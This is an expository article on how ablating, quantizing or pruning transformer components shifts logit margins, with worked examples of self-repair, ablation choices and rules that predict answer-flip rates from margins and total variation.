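# How Changes to a Model's Components Flip Its Answers, and What Logit Margins Predict

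## Components, logits and margins

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and scores every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same design. Engineers alter a trained transformer to reduce the memory and computation it needs, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits or leaving out whole layers. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks produce their outputs, switch off pieces to learn what those pieces do. Both kinds of change can alter the model's answers to the same questions, turning some right answers wrong and, more surprisingly, some wrong answers right. Much of this surprise goes away once one knows how close the answers' scores were before the change, which requires understanding where the scores come from.

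### Where the scores come from

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, each carrying information from some token positions to others. The MLP block works on each position separately.

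An attention layer's output can be written as a sum with one term per head, so removing a head means dropping one term. Textbook descriptions obscure this because they stack the results of all the heads and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which turns the product into the sum. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" for anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a whole attention layer, one head, an MLP block or a single neuron inside it.

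The model first normalizes the finished stream by dividing the vector by a measure of its size. The unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the vector into one raw score per token, called the logit. This last step is linear, so each component's output raises or lowers each token's logit by a definite amount, which Rushing and Nanda call the component's direct effect.

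This accounting is not quite exact. Elhage and colleagues set normalization aside as a simplification, but Rushing and Nanda show that removing a head usually shortens the vector, so normalization divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream comes out larger. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that head contributed most, the divisor shrank in about 91% of cases when they swapped in the head's output from unrelated text, and in every case when they set the output to zero. This rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same positive factor (leaving aside any constant bias), so it can widen or narrow the gaps between answers but cannot by itself change which answer ranks first. Later components are a bigger complication because they take the altered stream as input and change their own outputs. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 may therefore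 lower the right token's logit by only 0.2.

A single running sum is also no longer universal. In the standard design, each layer adds its output to a single stream. Hyper-connections instead keep several streams in parallel. Learned matrices mix the streams with one another, combine them into one input for the layer, and spread the layer's output back over them. DeepSeek (2026) lists a version of this design in the model card for its V4 models, and Sebastian Raschka reports that V4-Pro and V4-Flash use four streams. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not transfer directly. The arithmetic of margins still applies because it uses only the final logits.

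### From logits to probabilities

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. The softmax denominator cancels when one option's probability is divided by another's, so the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. For multiple-choice questions, experimenters typically compare the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D. The log-probability difference between any two of these tokens is the same whether the softmax runs over the four letters or the whole vocabulary.

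With two options and a gap of m between their logits, the formula gives the option with the higher logit a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). That is 1 / 1.819, or about 55%, for a gap of 0.2, and 1 / 1.050, or about 95%, for a gap of 3. Each additional unit of gap multiplies that option's odds by about 2.7.

Adding more options can only lower these probabilities. If three rivals all have logits 0.2 below the leader's, the leader gets 29%; if all three are 3 below, it gets 87%. The 95% is the share of probability the model assigns to the leader, and how often the model is right at that level depends on its calibration.

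The conversion from logits to probabilities is steep when two options are nearly tied and flat when one is far ahead. Adding 2 to one of two tied logits raises that option's probability from 50% to 88%. Adding 2 to an option already ahead by 4 raises it from 98.2% to 99.8%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the same +2 can change a probability by anywhere from 1 to 40 percentage points. This is the main reason they prefer logit differences to probabilities when measuring what a component does. Each component adds to the logits, and the resulting change in probability depends on what all the other components have already contributed.

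### Two margins

The top-two margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, so it can be computed without knowing the right answer. The signed margin is the right option's logit minus the highest wrong option's logit. It is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define it equivalently as the smallest difference between the right option's logit and any wrong option's logit. They treat it as a measure of "decision reserve" and note that it does not independently measure competence.

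The two margins are equal when the model answers correctly, but they can differ greatly when it answers incorrectly. The top-two margin then compares the model's wrong answer with the second-ranked option, and the correct option's logit may be far below both.

Published margins are not all in the same unit, so they are easy to confuse. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) both use the gap between log-probabilities, which equals the logit gap. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) and *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) subtract probabilities instead. The latter kept only questions with a gap of at least 0.10, because nearly tied answers could change when the model ran on a different graphics processor. A probability gap of 0.10 corresponds to a logit margin of 0.2 if the top two options hold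 all the probability between them, and 0.4 if they hold only half of it.

### The exact condition for a changed answer

Suppose a perturbation, meaning any change to the network's weights or internal outputs while the question stays the same, moves each option's logit from z to z + d. A rival ends up above the old leader when

z(rival) + d(rival) > z(leader) + d(leader)

and moving the terms around gives

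d(rival) − d(leader) > z(leader) − z(rival).

The answer changes if at least one rival's logit gains on the leader's by more than the original gap between them, and otherwise it stays the same. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state and prove the condition in this form in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, and they acknowledge that it is only a rearrangement. It is still useful because it identifies which perturbations can change an answer. Raising every logit by 5 changes no answers. Raising only the runner-up's logit by 0.3 changes every answer whose top-two margin was below 0.3.

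The runner-up's logit is closest to the leader's, but a lower-ranked option can overtake both if the perturbation favours it enough. In Felicio's analysis, the number of changed answers roughly followed a square-root trend overall as the perturbation grew, but changes in which a third token overtook the leader increased faster than that in every pairing of model and text.

A cruder test needs only the size of the largest shift. In the worst case, the leader's logit falls by that amount and a rival's rises by it, so the answer cannot change while twice the largest shift is below the top-two margin. With a margin of 3, for example, shifts of up to 1.4 in either direction cannot change the answer. Du and colleagues consider this bound safe but loose, because the tokens whose logits move most are rarely the two in contention. By the same reasoning, if an answer did change, its original margin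 was at most the leader's absolute shift plus the largest absolute shift among its rivals. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves this for image classifiers perturbed by altering the image, but the algebra is the same whatever moved the logits.

Exact ties fall outside the condition, but they do occur. Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Felicio reports that logits in this format fall on a grid with a spacing of 0.0625 to 0.25, and that the two highest logits tie exactly at a median of 1.16% of steps and 6.21% in the worst case. The software's tie-breaking rule then picks the answer. A margin of 0.2 is about one to three grid spacings.

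### One question, four outcomes

The table below gives invented logits for the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with the options Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth. The first row shows the unperturbed model, and the next three rows each show it under a different perturbation. The last row shows the corrected model from the row above after a further perturbation.

| | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra (right) | Perth | Top-two margin | Signed margin | Outcome |
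|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −3.0 | wrong |
| Small shifts | 4.9 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −2.7 | wrong to wrong |
| Large shifts, mostly shared | 6.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | −2.0 | no change |
| Large shifts towards Canberra | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.3 | gain |
| Small shifts to the corrected model | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | loss |

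The unperturbed model gives Sydney 53%, Melbourne 43% and Canberra less than 3%. The top-two margin is only 0.2, so the answer is fragile, and in the second row Melbourne gains 0.3 on Sydney, which is enough to flip it. But both cities are wrong. Canberra, the correct answer, would have to gain more than 3.0 on Sydney, fifteen times as much as Melbourne needed. A small top-two margin is therefore a reason to expect the answer to change, but not to expect the new answer to be correct.

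If a small perturbation changes the model's wrong answer to this question, the new answer has almost no chance of being right. The chance is higher on average across many questions. A wrong answer to a four-option question can change to any of three other options, one of which is right, so about a third of changes would produce the right answer if the three were equally likely. Dutta and colleagues start from that figure and find that the actual share is typically somewhat higher, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

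The logits shift far more in the third row than in the second, but the answer stays the same because Sydney's logit rose along with the rest. Canberra's logit did get closer to Sydney's, narrowing the gap from 3.0 to 2.0. But accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so an experimenter who recorded only accuracy would conclude that the perturbation had no effect.

In the fourth row, Canberra's logit rises by 3.3 relative to Sydney's and also passes Melbourne's, so the answer becomes correct, which is a gain. Almost half of the 3.3 came from Sydney's logit falling. This deserves some suspicion, because Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a change that merely damages the model and flattens its logits also shrinks a wrong answer's lead. Checking the individual logits as well as their difference is therefore useful. The corrected answer leads by only 0.3, and in the last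 row Sydney's logit rises by 0.4 relative to Canberra's, so the answer becomes wrong again, which is a loss.

Papers differ on which of these rows they count. Felicio and *Sirius-Tiamat* count any change of the top choice as a flip, including the second row. Dutta and colleagues leave wrong-to-wrong changes out of their main figure, but report that including them would raise it by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, and by 43% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Flip rates from different papers may therefore measure different things.

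Accuracy shows even less, because gains and losses cancel out. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 school mathematics problems in two 16-bit number formats, a change that affects arithmetic throughout the network rather than in one component. The model scored 27% in the first format and 28% in the second, but it solved 9 problems only in the first and 10 only in the second.

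## Choosing a perturbation and measuring the margin shift

How much the gap between the top answer's logit and a rival's narrows depends on the perturbation. Two people who both report "removing" the same attention head may have made very different changes. An experimenter has to choose a component, a replacement value for its output, how much of the original output to keep, and how many components to change together.

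### What to remove and what to put in its place

Small components, such as single neurons or heads, suit questions about what a part does, while engineers who want a smaller or faster model usually remove larger ones. A component also produces a separate output at every token position. Ablating a head only at the last position, where the model gives its answer, leaves intact whatever the head wrote at earlier positions, and later layers can still fetch it from there. (A slip in the code can also ablate something other than the intended output.)

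Researchers commonly replace a component's output with one of three values. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, usually an unrelated one.

Zero and mean ablation can name different heads as the important one. Take a multiple-choice question whose right answer is A, and two heads with invented contributions. Head 1 adds about 2.0 to the logit of A on almost every question, whatever the subject. Head 2 favours different letters on different questions, so its average contribution to A is zero, but on this question it adds 0.8. Leaving aside any response from later layers, the lead of A shrinks as follows:

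| | Contribution to A here | Average contribution to A | Drop under zero ablation | Drop under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Head 2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Zero ablation picks out head 1 and mean ablation picks out head 2. Both measurements are correct. Head 1 raises the score of the letter A regardless of the question. Zeroing the head removes this effect, while replacing its output with the average preserves it. Head 2 contributes something specific to this question. A researcher looking for the source of the model's knowledge would therefore want head 2, while an engineer about to delete a head would need the zero-ablation results, because deleting a head is the same as setting its output to zero.

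But zeroing a component can also change the logits through normalization. Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where no later component could respond. On some tokens, the correct token's logit rose even though the head had been contributing to it, which only normalization could have caused. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or hold the normalization divisor fixed, and they warn that any ablation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce.

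### How much to remove

An experimenter can also multiply a component's output by a factor between 0 and 1 instead of replacing it, which makes it possible to compare models fairly. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Certain heads, which they call retrieval heads, find the right name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. They tested six Pythia models that differ in size but saw the same training text in the same order. Zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads in each model removed between 1.3 and 3.7 logits of direct contribution, so removing the same number of heads did very different amounts of damage. For their main comparison, they instead removed heads until the lost contribution reached a chosen target, scaling down the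 last head where removing all of it would have overshot.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement value on one scale. They use pairs of statements that differ in a single fact, one true and one false, and ask the model for a verdict. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. The dose is a replacement value's distance from this midpoint divided by half the gap between the two activations, counted as positive on the side of the current statement's own activation. On the true statement, an activation of 6 is therefore a dose of +1, 4 is 0, and 2 is −1. A dose of −1 makes the neuron behave as if the statement were false.

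Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 4) / 2 = −2. This reverses the signal rather than just removing it, and does so twice as strongly as a swap with the false statement would. On the false statement, zeroing gives +2, which strengthens the signal. If the two activations had been 4.5 and 3.5, zeroing on the true statement would have given a dose of −8. Zeroing one neuron across a whole dataset therefore applies a different dose on every question, sometimes with the opposite sign. Mean ablation usually gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be further from 0 on individual pairs when the gap between their activations is small.

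### Putting different perturbations on one scale

Perturbations that change many parts at once differ in what they do to the network and in the setting that controls their strength:

| Perturbation | What it does | What sets its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Random head masking | zero-ablates a random set of heads | share of heads |
| Gaussian weight noise | adds a random number to each weight | standard deviation of those numbers |
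| Rounding (quantization) | moves each weight to the nearest of a few levels | spacing of the levels |
| Pruning | sets chosen weights, or the outputs of chosen heads, to zero | share removed and the rule for choosing |
| Layer removal | zero-ablates all of a layer's heads and its MLP block | number and position of layers |

Some of these perturbations can be described in terms of others. Head masking and layer removal both zero-ablate groups of components. Rounding resembles adding small, bounded noise to the weights. If the rounding levels are 0.1 apart, a weight within their range moves by at most 0.05, and if the errors are spread evenly between -0.05 and 0.05, their standard deviation is about 0.03. But there is no fixed conversion between masking a tenth of the heads and rounding weights to 4 bits, and even two equally large changes to the weights can move the logits by very different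 amounts.

The outputs provide a common scale for comparing perturbations. For each question, the experimenter records every option's logit before and after the perturbation. The margin shift is the new margin minus the old one. All the options are needed because the strongest rival before the change may not be the strongest afterwards, in which case the shift in the signed margin depends on three options' logits.

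Averages over many questions need a measure that covers the whole distribution. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the probabilities before and after, so a move from 60/40 to 50/50 scores 0.1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead averages the change in each token's log-probability, weighted by the token's original probability. Two perturbations that are equally strong by one measure may differ by the other. Felicio added Gaussian noise to the 64 highest logits and compared the results with those of real compression methods, which alter weights throughout the network. At the same KL divergence, the noise produced a median of 11% more total variation and 14% more changed answers than the compression methods did. Matching on KL divergence therefore makes the noise look more disruptive, but most of the difference disappears after matching on total variation.

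Some answers change without any deliberate perturbation, because of a different inference engine, a restart or a different batch. *Sirius-Tiamat* describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, who subtract these changes before reporting the effect of rounding. The same subtraction makes sense for ablations that shift margins only slightly.

### Why the direct contribution does not predict the shift

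A component's direct contribution to the logits is easy to compute from a single run, so it would be convenient if it also gave the margin shift from removing that component. It usually overstates it. Rushing and Nanda measure the discrepancy as

self-repair = observed change in the logit − change in the component's direct contribution.

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, and resample ablation brings its direct contribution close to zero. The expected change in the logit is then about −0.5. If the logit actually falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Suppose also that the right answer led by 0.3 and the rival's logit does not move. Going by the direct contribution alone, the answer should change, since 0.5 is more than 0.3, but the lead only shrinks to 0.1 and the answer stays the same. If the rival's logit also fell by 0.1, the lead would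 be 0.2. Self-repair of a margin can be calculated the same way, using the difference between the two logits instead of a single logit.

Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time in several models, using a million tokens of ordinary training text for the smaller ones. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but for a single head the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit. For some heads, they found no clear correlation between the direct contribution and the observed change. A direct contribution of 0.5 on one question is therefore weak evidence of whether removing the head would change the answer.

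**Normalization** accounts for part of this. Let r be the old divisor over the new one, usually slightly above 1 after an ablation. If nothing else in the network responds, Rushing and Nanda's formula for a single logit gives, for a margin,

new margin = r × (old margin − the head's contribution to the margin).

With r = 1.02 and a contribution of 0.5, an old margin of 10 becomes 9.69 instead of 9.5. Normalization adds back 0.19 logits, more than a third of what the ablation removed. An old margin of 0.3 becomes −0.204 instead of −0.2, so the answer changes either way. Normalization thus makes ablations look less damaging mainly when the old margin is large.

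In 2024 Rushing and Nanda put the normalization effect at perhaps 30%. Their introduction presents this as a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the head's whole direct contribution, after capping each token's value between 0 and 100%. They call the figure directional. Later measurements on other tasks have been smaller. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to normalization.

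**Erasure** is a different mechanism, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one writes. If an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to that head by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in the last MLP block to a few such neurons, though they differed between prompts.

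Attention heads can do the same. Copy-suppression heads attend to a name that the model is about to predict and lower its logit, and they relax when the signal for that name weakens. Gupta and colleagues account for this exactly. They start with the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost, then subtract the suppression released, the extra support from all other components (the backup response) and the normalization effect. What remains is the fall in the margin between the two names. The figures below are mean logits over 2,000 sentences:

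| Model | Contribution lost | Suppression released | Backup response | Normalization | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The damage was about the same in all three models, but the two smaller ones compensated more in this task. Their margins rose slightly, while the 12B model's fell by 0.58. The backup response is nearly equal at 410M and 12B, so the difference between those two comes mainly from suppression. Before any damage, the suppression heads were subtracting about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the 12B model had little suppression to remove. The 1B model compensated differently, with no help from suppression.

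The small backup response at 12B, a net change of only 0.07 in the remaining heads' direct contributions, also understates how much those heads compensate. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads at their original outputs, the fall in the margin grew from 0.58 to 0.88, so those heads had been preventing a further fall of 0.30.

Rounding gave similar results. When ten retrieval heads of the 410M model were rounded to 4 bits with deliberately poor levels, they lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the margin fell by 0.54. With better-chosen levels, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% at 410M to 91% at 12B. But repair averaged around zero when a random half of the heads was masked. Such a mask can also remove the heads that would have compensated. These results come from one retrieval task built from sentence templates, and a fall in the mean margin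 does not show how many answers changed.

### Does the network repair itself?

The word "self-repair" suggests that components switch on when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. In their account a later component is always responding to the earlier one, and an ablation merely shows the response at a different dose. They fit a straight line for each later component:

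contribution to the margin = own part + slope × dose.

A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. For example, a counterweight with an own part of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 in the intact model (dose +1), which opposes the right verdict. It contributes +1 at dose 0 and +4 at dose −1. An experimenter who compared only the intact and ablated models would report that a backup component had become active, with a strength of 3 if the replacement value set the dose to 0, or 6 if it set the dose to −1.

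They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by varying the dose applied to the one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the true/false verdict. Of the 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to the components' contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted their contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

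This is good evidence that compensation grows gradually with the size of the disturbance, at least for this task, but it explains less than the paper's framing suggests. The half doses lie between the fitted ones, so, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, another smooth curve might have fitted equally well. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer applies, and zero ablation can produce doses in that range. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Uneven doses would produce noise like the noise Rushing and Nanda saw, but nobody has yet shown that they account for it in whole heads on ordinary text.

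The copy-suppression results fit the idea, since the suppression was present before any ablation. The backup heads fit it less well. When Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' signal from the backup heads' input but left it in place everywhere else, the backup response did not appear. The backup heads seem to react to wider changes in the network. For predicting margins, this dispute matters less than a point common to both accounts, which is that the size of the response depends on how much of the signal the experimenter removed, so a shift measured under one ablation cannot simply be substituted for the shift under another.

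### Why small random changes are often absorbed

Many perturbations leave an answer unchanged without any component compensating for another. This is partly because the margin between two options depends on the final vector's position along one particular direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so a random change to the final vector moves the margin far less than a change of the same length along the direction that determines the margin.

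Besides geometry, the effect of a perturbation depends on whether it starts from a real activation. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim rotated an early activation vector in GPT-2 small towards random directions. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When he started from an artificial vector with similar statistics, the output began changing at once. Real activations thus sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the output becomes highly sensitive at the edges of such regions, and that the regions become more sharply defined with more training or a larger model.

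Plateaus also depend on where in the model you make the change. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, blended the activations from two prompts that differed only in their last token and tracked the blend through GPT-2 Large. Each further layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. Holding the MLP blocks' outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. An early perturbation therefore passes through many layers that can shrink it, or amplify it if it crosses a boundary, while a perturbation in the last layer affects the logits almost directly.

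One proposed explanation starts from superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. The directions for different concepts must then overlap slightly, so each active concept leaks a little into the others. To compute reliably, the network must suppress this leakage while still responding to real concepts. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested for this suppression in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They obtained candidate concept directions by subtracting average activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then perturbed an early layer along one direction, a second direction, and mixtures of the two, and measured how large each perturbation had to be before a late layer's activations moved past a threshold.

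The sizes needed follow a curve of the form

(x / x₁)ᵖ + (y / y₁)ᵖ = 1,

where x and y are the parts of the perturbation along the two directions, and x₁ and y₁ are the amounts needed along each direction alone. If p is 2, only the overall size matters once each direction has its own scale. If p is above 2, a mixture has to be larger than a pure change, which is what error correction favouring particular directions would produce. The mean p was 2.42 for the candidate concept directions (median 2.30) and between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control. Values above 2 recurred in all six models they tested.

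The effect is consistent but modest. At p = 2.3, a change split evenly between two directions has to be about 5% larger than a change along only one. If the formula also held for a change spread evenly over 1,000 directions, which was not tested, that change would have to be about 57% larger. The effect may be weak partly because the candidate directions are imperfect. In a toy model with known concept directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the candidate directions were rotated away from the known ones.

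The controls matter because Heimersheim had earlier reported that directions between real activations were more sensitive than random ones, but later doubted that result because the baseline had problems. The 2026 test includes a stricter control, made from differences between unrelated activations, which gave a p of 2.05. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether plateaus come from error correction or from some other learned robustness. In preliminary work, they also found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like concepts.

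Removing a head differs from adding random noise because later layers may have learned to use the head's output, so removing it is likely to move the network along directions that matter. The amount of random noise a model tolerates is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep its answer after losing a head whose output is the same size. None of these plateau experiments counted changed answers, so the practical size of this difference is unmeasured.

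## Predicting which answers will change

Running the perturbed model on every question is the only certain way to find out which answers a perturbation changes. But the original model's margins can still give a useful forecast when combined with a rough estimate of how far the perturbation usually moves a margin. The simplest method treats this shift as random noise.

### The chance that one answer changes

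Suppose an answer leads its closest rival by a margin m, and the perturbation adds a shift e to that margin. The rival overtakes if e is below −m. Suppose also that the shifts over many questions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then

chance of a change = Φ(−m / σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution lying below x. Only the ratio of margin to spread matters:

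| Margin | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | about one in a billion | 0.13% | 6.7% |

Removing a head always gives the same result for the same question, so the 31% is the share of answers with a margin of 0.25 that are expected to change. Treating the shift as noise still makes sense because Rushing and Nanda found that the effect of removing a head varies a lot from token to token in ways that its direct contribution does not explain.

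Estimating σ requires a trial run of both models on a sample of questions. For each question, the change in margin is the new model's margin minus the old model's, measured between the same two options. The standard deviation of these changes is the estimate of σ. If the logits shift independently, each with standard deviation s, the margin between two of them shifts with standard deviation √2 × s, so an s of about 0.35 gives a σ of 0.5.

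The rule assumes that only one competing answer is close enough to matter, that the perturbation narrows margins as often as it widens them, and that large and small margins change by similar amounts. These are strong assumptions, and each fails somewhere in the evidence below.

### From single answers to a flip rate

The same reasoning predicts how many answers will change in total. Let ρ be the density of margins at zero, meaning the share of answers per logit of margin just above a tie. If 2% of answers have margins below 0.1, ρ is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2.

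A shift of size a towards the rival changes every answer whose margin is below a, which is a share of about ρ × a. Only half of the shifts go in that direction. Averaging over shifts of all sizes gives

flip rate ≈ ρ × mean absolute shift ÷ 2.

For normal shifts with σ = 0.5, the mean absolute shift is about 0.4, so the flip rate is 0.2 × 0.4 / 2 = 4%. Averaging Φ(−m/σ) over all the margins gives the same result if the density of margins is roughly constant over the range the shifts can reach. Answers with large margins don't enter the calculation. Two models with the same accuracy and the same shifts can therefore differ in how many answers change, with one changing twice as many because it has twice as many near ties.

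Felicio derives this rule for compressed language models and checks its parts against measurements. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Nine kinds of perturbation produced the copies, including rounding, pruning, adding random noise to the weights and removing whole layers. The original and altered models read identical text, and Felicio compares the token each one ranks first at every position. A flip is therefore a changed choice of next token, not a changed answer to an exam question.

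The shifts were nearly symmetric, as assumed. At positions where the top two tokens were less than 1 logit apart, a median of 50.4% of the shifts favoured the rival. The measured flip rate was typically between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted rate, depending on the type of text.

This agreement slightly overstates the rule's accuracy. In roughly 13% of the flips, an answer other than the runner-up overtook the leader, and the rule doesn't count such cases. Since the totals still match, swaps between the top two must have been rarer than predicted. This would be expected if margins become less common farther from zero, and Felicio found that they do.

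Applying the rule requires precise logits, because on the coarse grid of bf16 no margin can fall between an exact tie and the first grid step. In that format, Felicio's estimate of ρ was negative for 50 of 54 model-text pairs, and all the margin analyses use a 32-bit output layer instead.

### Reading the flip rate from total variation

Published reports on compressed models rarely give margins. They more often give a divergence between the original and altered probabilities, and Felicio asks which divergence can be used to estimate how many decisions changed. Total variation approximately equals the flip rate. Across all 802 copies, the flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that about 4% of next-token choices changed.

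The density rule helps explain why the ratio is close to 1. With two options, total variation is just the change in the leader's probability. That probability rises from 50% at a margin of zero to nearly 100% at a large margin, so its slope, added up over all positive margins, comes to ½. If margins are spread evenly with density ρ, the average total variation from small shifts is therefore

ρ × mean absolute shift × ½,

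which is the density rule again.

Real models differ from this simple case in two ways that largely cancel. Margins are less common farther from zero, so fewer positions add total variation without adding flips. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation but mostly does not decide the answer. The ratio was about 1.00 on school mathematics problems and 1.21 on ordinary encyclopedia text.

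None of this guarantees a ratio near 1. The only strict guarantee is that a decision cannot change unless the total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. For example, changing an answer that leads by 60% to 20% takes a total variation of at least 0.2. Felicio turns this into an upper limit on the flip rate, but the median altered copy had a flip rate of only 16% of that limit.

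KL divergence is harder to convert into an estimate of flips because it grows with the square of the shift, so one has to take its square root. If two options are tied and one logit moves by 0.1, total variation is 0.025 and KL divergence is 0.00125. Doubling the shift to 0.2 doubles total variation to 0.05 but quadruples KL divergence to 0.005.

Reports give KL divergence averaged over a whole text, and the same square root of that average can correspond to very different numbers of flips. Suppose one text has a divergence of 0.01 at each of 100 positions, while another has a divergence of 1 at one position and 0 at the other 99. Both average 0.01, but the average of the square roots is 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second. Mathematics problems resemble the second text, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens account for almost all the divergence. Across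 models and texts, the number of flips per unit of root KL divergence varied about fourfold.

Within a single model and text, this hardly matters. Felicio compared pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, and KL divergence ranked only 0.2% of these pairs in the wrong order. When the pairs came from different models and texts, KL divergence misranked 10.8% of them, while total variation misranked 1.3%.

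Felicio also registered predictions before collecting new data. On computer code, which the original analysis had not included, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested. In a test on three new models, 37 of 38 compressed checkpoints stayed within the expected range, although the median fell to 0.91 for one model on code. The relation therefore holds to within about 10% or 20%, which is accurate enough for interpreting a published figure. When both models are available, counting the flips takes no more work than computing a divergence.

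### Testing the Gaussian rule on reward models

The tests so far concern totals. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) applies a stricter test to reward models by checking whether Φ(−m/σ) holds at each margin. Reward models are language models adapted to output a single score for a response, and developers use these scores to pick the better of two candidates. The margin is the difference between the two scores. This setting is close to ideal for the rule because there is no third candidate that could overtake the leader.

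One experiment compared 6,765 decisions from each of six reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, before and after rounding their weights to 4 bits. σ was measured from the score differences alone, without fitting it to the flips. When each margin was divided by its model's σ, the flip rates of all six models were close to the predicted curve under one common rounding method. Across models and rounding methods, 89% to 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ.

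The predicted total was nevertheless too high in all 30 settings, typically by 20 to 45%, even when Shewale and colleagues estimated σ on separate data. They did not establish why. One possible reason is that rounding partly shrinks all margins in proportion. If every margin shrank by a tenth, the shifts would have a sizeable standard deviation but no decision would change, so predictions based on σ would be too high. They observed some shrinkage, but accounting for it did not improve their predictions on new data.

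The rule may also explain why small models are fragile. Under the same rounding method, σ was 0.34 times the overall spread of margins in the 0.6B model and 0.10 times in the 8B model. The share of decisions with margins below 2σ was 24.9% in the smaller model and 7.0% in the larger one, and the flip rate was 6.8% and 1.2%. That share had a correlation of 0.96 with the flip rate, compared with 0.78 for raw σ, because models differ in the scale of their scores.

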